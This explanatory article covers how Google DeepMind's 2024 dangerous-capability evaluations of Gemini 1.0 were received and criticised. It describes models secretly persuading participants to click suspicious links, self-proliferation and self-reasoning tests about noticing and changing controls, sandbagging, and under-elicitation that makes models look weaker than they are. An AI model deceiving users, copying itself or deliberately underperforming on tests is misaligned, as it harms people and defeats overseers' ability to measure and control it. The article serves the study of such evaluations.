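# How Mary Phuong's dangerous-capability evaluations were received and criticised

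## What the 2024 paper tested and what it concluded

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or deceiving people, regardless of how the model normally behaves. In March 2024 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a broad set of these tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024). The team tried them on Gemini 1.0, the family of language models that Google had released the previous December, and found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. Researchers and commentators have since argued about whether the team tried hard enough to draw out the models' abilities, whether failing a test shows that a model is safe, how much Google DeepMind disclosed, and which decisions depended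 on the results.

Mary Phuong, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, is the first of the 2024 paper's 25 listed authors. She and her co-authors wanted to lay the groundwork for a science of testing for dangerous abilities before more capable models arrived, and they treated their tests of Gemini 1.0 as a pilot. She now works on security and monitoring to prevent a model with bad aims from doing severe damage inside the company that runs it, according to MATS's *Mary Phuong*, a short profile from a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers.

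### Why ordinary benchmarks were not enough

The case for separate tests goes back to a framework that Google DeepMind published with outside researchers in 2023. Developers already had benchmarks for misleading statements, biased decisions and copied text, but these could not show whether a model was able to run a cyber-attack. Developers had no good reason to assume it wasn't, because general-purpose models pick up abilities in training that nobody set out to teach them. *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, the company's post announcing the framework, separated what a model is able to do from how prone it is to do harm. As a rule of thumb, it proposed treating a system as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that its aims were bad.

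Phuong's tests measure only what a model is able to do. A model that refuses every harmful request could still count as dangerous by this standard, since someone might get around the refusals.

Google also handles these tests differently from the ones its developers use day to day. According to *Gemini* (2023), the Gemini team's technical report on the models, a group outside model development runs them, usually at the end of a major stage of training. The group keeps its test material to itself and passes back only general lessons, so that developers cannot tune a model to the questions. It runs the dangerous-capability tests only on versions with greater or new abilities, whereas every version that goes into a Google product gets the routine checks for harmful content. In the same report, the team briefly summarised the Gemini 1.0 findings and promised a fuller paper, which became Phuong's.

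### The four areas

The persuasion and deception tests put a model in conversation with paid participants from the website Prolific. In the "Hidden Agenda" task, participants expect a chatbot that will help them learn something new, but the model has a secret goal, such as getting them to click a suspicious link. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on a later Google model that went through the same tests, reports that 18% of participants clicked the link for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the strongest model of its family, and 43% for the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro. Google's researchers thought the trusting atmosphere of a paid study probably helped all the models, so neither figure is a good guide to how a stranger would react to a suspicious message at home. Other tests measured how well a model built rapport, whether it could talk someone out of a correct belief, and how much of a £20 bonus it could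 persuade a participant to give to charity. On the charity task, no model did significantly better than simply asking people for the money without a conversation.

For cyber-security, the team relied mainly on capture-the-flag tasks, hacking exercises that a model solves by finding a hidden string of text on a simulated server. In one, the model must find an administrator's password in an application's database. This task belongs to a set of 13 that the team built in-house and that Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* reproduces as part of an open library of AI tests. The set covers weaknesses in websites, password guessing, and ways for an ordinary user of a Linux machine to gain an administrator's powers. These are toy problems. Phuong (2024) acknowledged in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk she gave that July, that people design such exercises mostly for entertainment and training.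 In a separate group of tests, models had to recognise security flaws in source code.

Self-proliferation means an AI agent's ability to start copies of itself or other agents on new machines, and to acquire the money and computing power that keep them running. No single test can safely reproduce that from beginning to end, so the team broke the threat into component skills. The self-proliferation part of Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* lists ten tasks, including setting up an email account, installing a language model on a rented server and building a product. Gemini 1.0 Ultra could not complete even the easiest task, installing a Bitcoin wallet, without help. Recording only failures would reveal little about how close a model was to succeeding, so the team also scored partial progress, by dividing tasks into milestones and by measuring how much help a human expert had to give.

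Self-reasoning tests examine how well a model understands its own situation. Phuong reasoned that an AI system may at some point work out that it is an AI system and become aware of the controls around it, and that developers should know when this happens. Broadly, each test gives the model an ordinary task that it can finish only by noticing something about itself or the software it runs in and acting on it.

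Phuong and colleagues list biological and nuclear risk as a fifth topic in the abstract on Google DeepMind's website, but the abstract that circulated with the paper names only the four above. The team's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers were still under development. Google had already made some simpler checks for the Gemini report. Experts graded the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions in each of the biological, radiological and nuclear fields, and the team set more than 360 closed questions on chemical hazards. The team judged that the models were unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm. These dangers later became more central, and they make up one of the company's four main risk domains in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

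### Elicitation, scaffolding and the safety buffer

Most of the later criticism turns on three ideas, and the exercise with the administrator's password is enough to explain them.

A language model only produces text, so to attempt the exercise it needs scaffolding, software that lets it run commands, browse and act over many steps. The scaffolding runs each command the model writes, shows it the output and prompts it for the next one. In the Inspect Evals version this continues for up to 50 messages, and if the model gives up, the software prompts it to keep going. Without scaffolding, the model would fail however much it knew about hacking.

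Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Phuong's team gave a model ten attempts at each exercise in its own set and counted a single success as a pass. On a few exercises, including one that involves a database, it also pointed the model to a short list of candidate passwords. Such choices can make a large difference to the score. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of finding the password on each independent attempt. It passes 10% of the time with one attempt and about 65% of the time with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A tester who stops after one attempt will usually record a failure, even though the model can do the exercise. This is under-elicitation, which means testing with too little effort, so that the score understates the model's ability.

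Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can break into a poorly defended company's network without help. A developer who tests for exactly that will learn of the danger only after it has arrived, perhaps months after, because models improve between rounds of testing. It makes more sense to set the alarm at a lower score, such as solving most of the practice exercises. The gap between that score and the dangerous ability is the safety buffer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the policy that followed the paper in May 2024, sized the buffer to cover the progress the company expected between rounds of testing.

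Under-elicitation reduces the buffer. If testers draw out only part of what a model can do, its true ability may already be past the alarm threshold while its score is still below it. The buffer also depends on fairly smooth progress. In *AI #57*, a 2024 issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out this assumption in the paper's graph.

By Phuong's account, the 2024 tests were well below the dangerous level on this scale. She said in July 2024 that the link between the tests and the threats behind them was still very rough, and that the suite lacked very hard tests whose results would persuade people to take drastic action. A pass would therefore have been a reason to look more closely at a model, but would not have shown that it could cause a catastrophe.

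### The stated conclusion

The authors wrote, "We do not find evidence of strong dangerous capabilities in the models we evaluated," and said they flagged early warning signs.

According to the summary in *Gemini*, the models solved various entry-level hacking exercises but struggled with longer exploration and planning, and they were poor at spotting flaws in code. They sometimes deceived or influenced the people they talked to, though results were mixed overall. The agents did not come close to succeeding on most of the self-proliferation tasks. In the self-reasoning tests, the models generally failed to notice opportunities to change the software around them unless the testers gave hints.

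The models showed partial skills that did not yet amount to much, and the paper's wording fits those results. The wording is also narrower than it may first appear. It describes what a search found in particular models in early 2024, without claiming that Gemini 1.0 was safe, and its weight depends on how thorough the search was.

In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a research summary from later in 2024, the company's safety team nonetheless called the suite the broadest published so far and believed it had influenced the design of tests at other organisations.

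### How fast the scores rose

In her July talk, Phuong compared Gemini 1.0 Ultra with its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out two or three months later. She reported that scores had risen by 20% on most of the tests and by 10% on some measures of persuasion.

These are round numbers, and she did not say whether they were percentage points. The scores in *Gemma 2* suggest they were, and also show how uneven the rise was.

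| Measure | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Self-proliferation tasks finished unaided | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Milestones reached within those tasks | 16 of 45 (36%) | 25 of 45 (56%) |
| Participants who felt a personal connection with the chatbot | 69% | 82% |
| Participants who clicked a suspicious link | 18% | 36% |
| Participants who looked up an email address for the model | 18% | 12% |
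| Participants who ran obscure code on their computer | 14% | 17% |
| Accuracy on SecretPatch, a multiple-choice test on code security | 74% | 67% |

The newer model's milestone score was exactly 20 points higher, but neither model finished any tasks. Hacking results varied even more, as the newer model more than doubled the older model's score on the easiest set of exercises but still solved nothing in the hardest. Some of the persuasion and code-security scores went down. The rapport study had only 100 participants, so differences of a few points there may well be noise, but the general direction is clear.

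Phuong's next figure is more relevant to the disputes that followed. Her team had recently begun to work on elicitation in earnest, deliberately trying to push the scores up, and within a few weeks it had gained roughly another 30%. If her two figures are comparable, a few weeks of extra elicitation raised the scores more than a new model had. This makes it harder to treat the March results as a measure of the most that Gemini 1.0 could do. Phuong concluded that the team needed harder tests, and that the trend was so steep that developers had to define clear thresholds for action.

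### The forecasts

Late in 2023 the team also hired eight superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and asked them, among other things, when models would reach certain thresholds on the tests. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented these predictions as a possible part of a future early warning system, alongside the methods for measuring how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails.

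In July 2024 Phuong said the forecasters broadly agreed that the timelines were short, and she gave "2025 or 2027" for some of the critical capability levels. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a critical capability level is the ability at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. Test thresholds are meant to be reached earlier, to leave a buffer. In her brief remark, Phuong did not make clear whether the forecasters meant each date for a test threshold or a critical capability level.

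*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of the critical levels, in cyber-security or any other area, by the middle of 2025. But it was significantly better at helping with cyber-attacks than earlier Gemini models, so Google planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. This result covers only Google's models, whereas the forecasters were asked about frontier models in general, and some of their dates were as late as 2027.

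## First reactions and the authors' replies in 2024

Most of the early argument over the paper took place in newsletters and on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Mowshowitz went through the results and questioned the safety buffer in the same newsletter issue. One of the paper's co-authors answered him in the comments, speaking for neither Google DeepMind nor the other authors.

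### Why the weaker model sometimes did better

Mowshowitz noticed that Gemini 1.0 Ultra had done worse on many of the tasks than Gemini 1.0 Pro, which other tests had already shown to be less capable. On persuasion, Ultra did worse even in an "honest mode", where its safety training should not have held it back. He first guessed that fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, had damaged Ultra. But he also argued that if these tests ranked the more capable model lower, they could miss abilities that a model had.

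The co-author thought that much of the persuasion result came from things other than the models' ability. In the test where a chatbot tries to get someone to click a suspicious link, the team found that a model could do surprisingly well just by asking repeatedly, which the co-author had expected to make people suspicious. The models had probably learned to follow instructions in a short-sighted way, so they pushed the link in almost every message. Pro probably hadn't worked out that this would succeed and chosen it as a strategy. Ultra pushed the link less often and was subtler, which probably got it fewer clicks.

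This explains the odd ranking, but if the click rate depends partly on a habit of repeating the request, a low rate is poor evidence that a model cannot persuade people. Ultra's score might rise if someone told it to keep asking, even though its ability had not changed.

Mowshowitz also asked why Pro had beaten Ultra on five of nine self-proliferation tasks. He had misread the graph, on which lower scores were better. Pro was ahead on four tasks, all of which both models were extremely far from completing, while Ultra did better on the easier tasks. The co-author suggested that because developers mostly tune a model on tasks it can do, tuning might have made Ultra more confident in general, and so more reliable on easy tasks but more confidently wrong on hard ones. But the co-author wouldn't read much into the gaps between the models on the hard tasks, which were probably smaller than the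 noise in the method.

The noise matters more than the miscount because it makes the partial-progress scores less informative. According to the co-author, these scores could not reliably distinguish Google's strongest model from a weaker one on the hardest tasks.

Mowshowitz's complaint about scaffolding also rested partly on a misreading. The team had described its scaffolding as "minimal", and he objected that testers should give a model the tools it will have once the answer matters. The co-author replied that the word applied only to the persuasion tests. In the others, a model needed a fair amount of software just to use a terminal and a browser. But the co-author also named better scaffolding, tools and task-specific training as priorities for future work, so the two largely agreed on what the tests needed. Another reader wanted tests with as much scaffolding as possible and extra training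 on past successes and failures, and asked whether the team had hired human scammers for comparison. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know whether Pro's 43% click rate is alarming.

Mowshowitz then asked how these tests differed from ordinary benchmarks, since both measure what a model can do. The co-author agreed that they were similar, and said this was why the team called them dangerous-capability evaluations and not safety evaluations. Benchmark designers usually want current models to score above zero so that developers can measure improvements, but the team did not require this. On the tasks where a model had to modify itself, the co-author saw essentially no sign of ability. Models sometimes passed the easy versions, but those versions nearly gave away the answer and mostly tested whether a model could follow instructions. Mowshowitz suggested working out which scores on ordinary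 benchmarks imply a dangerous ability. The co-author said this would be a welcome way to save time, but expected it to be hard and thought developers would need to run both kinds of test.

The reply did not address the safety buffer. Mowshowitz had accepted that a large enough buffer would probably work, but warned that it might need to be very large. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), he raised a similar worry about the biology exercises that Anthropic, a rival AI company, had run on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the experts' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the new model had not crossed its next threshold, but wanted to know what score would have. He expected some future model to make a sudden jump, and was not convinced that Anthropic's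 method would catch it in advance. He didn't think the jump had happened yet, so he was making a prediction about such tests, not reporting that one had failed.

### Whether to test the base model

One reader wanted someone to run tests like these on the strongest base models, which are language models trained only to continue text and not yet fine-tuned. The reader thought only this would reveal what a model could do, and was worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of fine-tuning that trains a model to give answers people rate highly. If a developer used it to stop a model from talking about arithmetic, the model might stop doing sums in its answers but still be able to do them. Similarly, a developer might train a model not to describe a method of attack and then wrongly conclude that it couldn't.

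The co-author expected base models to score much worse. A base model does not reliably treat a request as an instruction, let alone keep working on it for dozens of steps, so it would fail many of the tests whatever it knew. The co-author also argued that when fine-tuning suppresses a skill, the model usually refuses outright, which testers notice and can get around.

The reader asked how certain it was that suppression would always be this obvious, especially in stronger models, and thought that also testing the base model was a reasonable precaution. The co-author put the chance that Gemini's base model would outperform the fine-tuned one at perhaps less than one in a million, assuming no mistake in the reasoning. The co-author thought it far more likely, and on some definitions almost certain, that the fine-tuned model sometimes avoided a subject without openly refusing, but said that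 testing the base model would not fix this.

The co-author and the reader may have been talking about different models. The co-author acknowledged that the reader might mean a base model with serious elicitation effort, or one that had learned to follow instructions from examples but had not gone through reinforcement learning. Either would be a fairer test than a raw base model. A further comment raised the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. The commenter argued that if a fine-tuned model might be sandbagging, developers should assume it has every dangerous ability they find in the base model. This cautious rule only helps if the base model can display the ability, which the co-author doubted.

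### The dispute over flawed tests

Another LessWrong commenter called the paper useful but thought that two groups of its tests were flawed.

The first group of tests measured how well models spot security flaws in source code. The commenter was confident that the samples in at least one data set, DiverseVul, had far too little context for anyone to tell whether the code was vulnerable. The commenter also thought that recognising which changes to a program fix a security problem was a poor measure of hacking ability, and that a model might do it mainly by reading the programmers' comments. The commenter knew of no human scores for comparison, and so could not tell whether a model that got 90% on DiverseVul would be far better or far worse than human experts. The commenter thought the team should probably have left these tests out.

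The replies mostly addressed persuasion and did not answer these criticisms. The results give the criticisms some support, since Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower on SecretPatch even though it improved on hacking and self-proliferation.

On persuasion, the commenter objected that much of the difficulty lies in deciding whom to influence and what to get them to do, and the tests gave the model both. One reply was that this depends on the threat, since a person misusing the model can choose the target and the goal, leaving the model only to persuade. The commenter had been thinking of an AI system acting mostly on its own, for example to copy itself out of a company's computers or to steer the company's decisions. They agreed that someone might use a model to sway huge numbers of voters, but thought it might be better to test political persuasion directly in that case. The reply suggested recruitment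 for violent ideologies as another possible threat, and defended general tests as simple and cheap.

Both sides doubted how much anyone could conclude from the persuasion scores, but they disagreed about publishing them. The commenter would have been tempted to move the scores to an appendix, and worried that including flawed tests set a somewhat bad precedent. The defender thought the scores were easily worth reporting. The commenter then admitted that they might be wrong about what researchers should publish, apologised for the tone of the original comment and changed "seriously flawed" to "flawed", but did not withdraw the technical objections.

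The commenter also asked whether the team had run the persuasion tests on a model trained to be honest, since that training might have limited its performance. Someone replying from the Google side did not give the exact set-up but recalled no trouble getting the model to lie.

### What the company disclosed

In *DeepMind*, a short post from the day after the paper came out, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) was delighted that the company was at last describing its tests in detail. When DeepMind also released code for some of them, he welcomed the chance for outsiders to check the tests and for other companies to adopt or improve them.

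Later that year he listed what AI developers should do and publish. A developer should release its results, tasks and methods. Where the tasks are dangerous, as with biological weapons, it should publish a small sample and offer to share more privately with governments, auditors and other companies. It should run the tests on a model fine-tuned to be helpful but not to refuse, which avoids most of the problems with raw base models. It should often allow several attempts, and read the transcripts to find failures caused by broken software or other easily fixed problems. If it keeps its scaffolding secret, it should show that the scaffolding works, for instance by comparing it with the best public alternative on the same model. Before releasing a model, it should give outside testers access and let them publish what they find.

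By these standards he tentatively ranked Google DeepMind first, slightly ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic and far ahead of Meta. He thought DeepMind had the best coverage of possible threats and the fullest reporting, but was the worst of the top three at sharing models with outside testers before release. He also noted that the company graded most abilities from 0 to 4 without deciding in advance which grade would matter, and that a model could get full marks on some of the tests and still be well short of a 4.

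The ranking is better evidence of the companies' openness than of the quality of their tests. He relied on the companies' own reports without examining individual tasks, and he admitted that he had not worked out which tests were good. A company could do well on much of his list even if its tests were as weak as the LessWrong commenter believed some of Google's were.

His list also contains a partial defence of the 2024 paper. He argued that easy tests and modest elicitation are fine when a model is far from dangerous, provided the developer has full tests ready by the time they are needed. That could well describe Gemini 1.0. But he warned that the difference between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and hard to predict, so a developer that relies on this defence needs a large safety buffer.

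### Commitments and the first Frontier Safety Framework

In March, Stein-Perlman had also pointed out that Google DeepMind had made no specific commitments about how it would respond to its test results. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such policies, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had suggested that his company might adopt one that year.

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May. It set critical capability levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company planned to run "early warning" tests for these levels and to plan a response when a model triggered a warning. It aimed to have the framework in place by early 2025.

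One criticism concerned how often to test. Google DeepMind aimed to retest after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's interval was fourfold and OpenAI's twofold. Over a 36-fold increase, Google's interval gives two rounds of testing and OpenAI's five. Longer intervals depend more on the assumption of smooth progress, which Mowshowitz had questioned in March.

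Testing after each sixfold increase in training effort also fit poorly with the alarm for self-proliferation that the paper had tentatively proposed. According to the paper, a model that set off the alarm would probably be within a sixfold increase of the critical level. Stein-Perlman's list included the objection that this was too close. If the critical level comes at four times the training effort that sets off the alarm, a model just short of the alarm at one test will be past the critical level by the next. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the interval between tests.

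Persuasion was one of the paper's main areas, but the framework had no critical level for it. In a detailed review, one writer called this strange and assumed that Google DeepMind would fix it. A reader disagreed, arguing that for the next few years persuasion was much less likely to enable extreme harm than hacking, autonomy or automated AI research, and guessed that the company's own safety team thought the same. That is a reasonable case for spending less effort on persuasion. But without a critical level, no persuasion score, however high, would by itself trigger a response under the framework. The reverse was true in biosecurity, where the company had set critical levels but was still developing its tests.

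The sharpest complaint was that the framework did not commit the company to anything. The same review called it weak and unambitious, because it listed levels of countermeasures but had no plan for matching them to dangers, though it also said the framework was far better than none. Stein-Perlman had noted that the word "commit" did not appear in it. In their research summary later in 2024, members of the company's safety team accepted that it contained no commitments, and explained that the science was young and good practice would have to evolve. One reader found this alarming, arguing that a promise to formulate a response plan after an alarm is a promise to do something unspecified, and that the company had not said what it would need to learn before it could promise more. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind later discussed the subject with the interviewer Rob Wiblin, who suggested that Shah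 was unenthusiastic about firm safety commitments. Shah first defined a commitment strictly, as a written plan of action on which a company says it will not change its mind. The 2024 framework could not meet that definition, since the company said from the start that it expected to revise it substantially.

In her July 2024 talk, Phuong used firmer language than the written policy, saying that Google DeepMind had "committed" to test for all seven threats in the framework and to put safety measures in place when the tests were triggered. But she also acknowledged that the tests were not ready to be relied on so heavily. She said they were "definitely not at the threshold" where her team thought radical action would be justified, and she called their link to the threats "very rough".

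An audience member asked how anyone could agree on where to draw such lines, given that a biology professor might also be able to help someone build a weapon. Phuong answered that wider access to knowledge is usually good, but perhaps not when it helps undergraduates build bioweapons. She hoped that tests would help people agree by showing what more powerful models might make possible. She did not think it was necessarily up to the AI companies to bring about that agreement, which she expected to take a broader conversation.

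## Re-tests of the paper's methods and scores

The co-author had admitted that the partial-progress scores were noisy, which could make them too high or too low. Between July and December 2024, two outside teams argued that the paper's numbers were too low. One checked the formulas behind the partial-progress scores, and the other got far better results on a set of hacking exercises that Gemini 1.0 had mostly failed.

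### Estimating small chances of success

The obvious way to measure how often a model can finish a task is to run the whole task many times, from end to end, and count:

chance of success ≈ successes ÷ attempts

This is right on average but works badly when success is rare. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about that many to see one success, and each attempt at a long task can take hours. Phuong's team therefore used other methods when a model never finished a task.

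The milestone method divides a task into parts that the model must complete in a fixed order. Testers start the model at each part as if it had already finished the earlier ones, measure how often it gets through, and multiply the results:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of completing the second milestone once the first is done. Suppose a task has two milestones and the model has a 1/20 chance at each. Its chance of finishing the task is 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400. In 100 end-to-end runs, about 95 would fail at the first milestone and so provide no data on the second, and there is a 78% chance that all 100 would fail. With 100 runs at each milestone, we can expect about five successes at each. This takes roughly the same amount of computing, since each run covers only part of the task, and the variance of the estimate is more than nine times lower.

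For parts where the model still made no progress, Phuong's team used expert best-of-N. At each step the model proposes N possible next actions, the testers sort them by how probable the model considers them, and a human expert picks the first one that looks useful. Picking option i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, so the first option costs one bit, the second about 2.6 and the third about 3.6. To turn the help into a chance of success, each choice contributes a factor of 1/(i(i + 1)):

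P(task) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1))

The possible factors are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. They shrink as the expert has to look further down the list of options, and over an infinite list they add up to 1, as probabilities should.

No step can score higher than 1/2, so the method underestimates the chance of success on easy tasks. Suppose a task has ten trivial steps, and every action the model proposes would work. The expert picks the first option each time, and the method gives (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024, or about 0.1%, although the true chance of success is close to 1.

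### Checking the estimates against known success rates

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on tasks easy enough to measure directly. They gave ten tasks to OpenAI's GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5, including debugging a program, working out who had failed to give a present in a gift exchange, and following a trail of puzzles through folders. They ran each task 100 times end to end, and each milestone 100 times. Phuong clarified the expert method for them, which makes it less likely that they misread it.

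They graded the end-to-end runs in two ways. Under the strict grading, a run succeeded only if the model submitted the right value at every milestone, in order. Nine of the ten true success rates fell within the milestone estimates' intervals. Under the looser grading, only the final answer had to be right, and seven of the ten true rates were above the intervals.

| Task | Right at every milestone | Right final answer | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Expert best-of-N estimate |
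|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating volumes of freon (GPT-4o) | 58% | 91% | 56% (65%) | 0.2% |
| Repeatedly doubling a number (GPT-3.5) | 96% | 96% | 95% (97%) | 0.4% |
| Editing and re-running a program (GPT-3.5) | 1% | 3% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% |

Two of the seven misses were smaller than two percentage points, which is within the noise of 100 runs. But on the freon task and the trail of puzzles, the true rate was more than 25 points above the upper limit. Models often reach the right answer by a route the testers did not plan for, and the milestone method gives no credit for it. For example, the team expected the model to work in kilometres per hour on one maths problem, but it worked in marathons per hour.

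For a safety test, the final answer is what counts, since someone who wants a working attack does not care what order the model worked in. How much this matters depends on the task. Phuong's Bitcoin wallet task suits the method because a model has to download the software before it can create a wallet, and create a wallet before it can generate an address. Her product-building task suits it less well, because two consecutive milestones, signing up for an online data service and installing some web software, could be done in either order.

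In the re-test, Højmark's team normally started each part of a task from one of the model's own successful attempts at the earlier parts, whereas Phuong's team had started from a human-written solution. When Højmark's team switched to a human-written start for the second half of the program-editing task, their estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, which was higher than the true rate under either grading. So the milestone method as Phuong's team used it could also give estimates that were too high, and the study does not show which error was larger in the 2024 paper.

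Expert best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little connection with the true rates. The highest was 14%, for a task that GPT-4o got right 76% of the time. The doubling task, which has eight milestones, is almost the same as the example of the trivial steps. If the expert accepts the first proposal at each of eight steps, the method gives (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%. The table shows this estimate for the doubling task, which GPT-3.5 completed 96% of the time.

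Rescaling the scores would not fix this. Højmark and colleagues point out that a tester can add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", and each one adds a bit of help while hardly changing the chance of success. With enough of these steps, the easy task gets the same score as a hard one, and no formula could convert that score into the right chance of success for both tasks.

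The factor can also be too generous. If only one of 16 proposals is useful but it happens to be at the top of the list, the method gives the model a 1/2 chance at that step, when about 1/16 would be more reasonable. The study found no overall estimate that was too high, but it had few hard steps where the factor could be too generous.

In an earlier write-up, the team had proposed a replacement called the expert completion ratio. The expert counts how many of the proposals would make progress, then continues with the best one. If three out of ten would help, the step counts as roughly 3/10, while a trivial step counts as nearly 1. The tester combines these fractions across the whole task. The method gave 98% on the doubling task, close to the truth, but only 24% on the freon task. It also assumes that a model never recovers from a bad step, which will become less realistic as models get better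 at correcting their mistakes. Højmark and colleagues left the ratio out of their September paper and recommended methods that engineers and physicists use to estimate the chance of rare events.

The study has clear limits. Phuong's team designed these methods for tasks that a model almost never finishes, but in nine of the ten tasks the model got the final answer right at least a quarter of the time. The team said it could not afford to measure true rates on much harder tasks. It did only three expert-guided runs for each task and left failed runs out of the average. The study included no dangerous tasks and no Gemini models.

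Even so, the flaw in expert best-of-N comes from the arithmetic, not the sample. A long task made up of easy steps will always look much harder than it is, and self-proliferation involves many long tasks. The criticism applies to any forecast that uses the estimated chances to predict when a model will succeed, because the forecast date will tend to be too late if the estimates are too low. It does not apply to the paper's simpler counts, such as Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 16 milestones out of 45, which involve no multiplication.

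### The hacking exercises

In December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that they had solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%) in InterCode-CTF. InterCode-CTF is a public collection of capture-the-flag tasks from a practice site for high-school students. Phuong's team had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81, which the new paper gives as 29%. The Palisade team concluded that earlier studies had not drawn out everything the models could do.

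Much else had changed between the two scores, though. The Palisade team used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, eight months newer than Gemini 1.0, and used OpenAI's o1-preview, released that September, to draw up the plans. The team's best agent had five attempts at each task, starting afresh each time. The team had also improved the agent by studying its failures on these same tasks, so it might do less well on new ones.

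The two teams tested slightly different sets of tasks, but this makes little difference. The Palisade team dropped 15 of the original 100, mostly because they needed websites that were no longer available. They say that Google DeepMind dropped the same 15 and seven more. That would leave 78 tasks, but the reported score is out of 81, so the exact overlap is unclear. Even if Palisade's agent solved all seven extra tasks, it would still have solved 74 of the other 78, or 95%.

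A more serious worry is that the OpenAI models had seen the tasks in training. The team became suspicious when an agent running on GPT-3.5 got stuck and submitted answers that belonged to other tasks. They then told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only a turn or two, and the team thought they were probably just easy. Leaving out all nine would still give a score of at least 72 of 76. But the check would not catch a model that remembered how to solve a task without remembering the answer. Turtayev and colleagues thought the training data probably included some of the tasks, and that this may help explain why GPT models started ahead of Gemini.

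Their results for GPT-4o alone are better evidence of under-elicitation, because the model and the 85 tasks stay the same:

| How the team ran GPT-4o | Tasks solved out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Simple agent, one attempt | 26 (31%) |
| Simple agent, ten attempts | 43 (51%) |
| Redesigned agent, five attempts | 79 (93%) |

The redesigned agent used ordinary techniques. It wrote out its reasoning before each command, made a plan early on, and had more turns and more software. With one attempt and the simple agent, GPT-4o scored about the same as Gemini 1.0 had in the paper. A tester who stopped there would have reported that the model failed most high-school hacking exercises, when it could solve nearly all of them. Memorised answers cannot easily explain a gain this large, because both agents used the same model, though better prompting and more attempts may have helped it recall a few.

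Some of what held the models back had little to do with hacking. When the team removed a feature that made the models write their commands and answers in the right format, the best agent's score fell from 81 to 73. The simple agent also ranked the models misleadingly. With one attempt each, the older GPT-4 solved 40 tasks and GPT-4o only 26. Mowshowitz had been puzzled in March to see Gemini 1.0 Ultra lose to a weaker model. The GPT-4 comparison shows that the set-up can cause such reversals, though it does not prove that it caused Ultra's.

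Turtayev and colleagues recount a similar result from June 2024, when Google's own Project Zero security team redesigned the agent for some of Meta's hacking tests and raised the score from 5% to 100% in one category and from 24% to 76% in another.

Phuong reported a 30% gain in July. This is the most direct evidence about the 2024 suite because it concerns Google's own models, but it is less precise because she did not say which test scores had improved. Her figure is not surprising, since GPT-4o gained 62 points on InterCode-CTF.

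Together these results make it likely that Gemini 1.0 could have scored well above 29% with more effort. How far above is unknown, because the Palisade team tested only OpenAI's models. Even a much higher score would not have shown that Gemini 1.0 was dangerous, since these were exercises for teenagers. The results do weaken the safety buffer. If a few weeks of ordinary engineering can triple a score, a developer who sets an alarm on that score needs to do the engineering first or set the alarm much lower.

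### Where cyber testing stands in December 2026

The InterCode-CTF scores are now of historical interest. Turtayev and colleagues called for harder tests, as Phuong had in July, and testers have since moved to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in three of ten attempts. The institute also reports the average number of steps each model completes, 22 in this case, and how that number grows as it lets the model process more text. The average measures partial progress without multiplying any probabilities.

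Less than eight months later, two OpenAI models beat a much harder range, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Both models solved it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took just over five hours. The institute had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last much longer.

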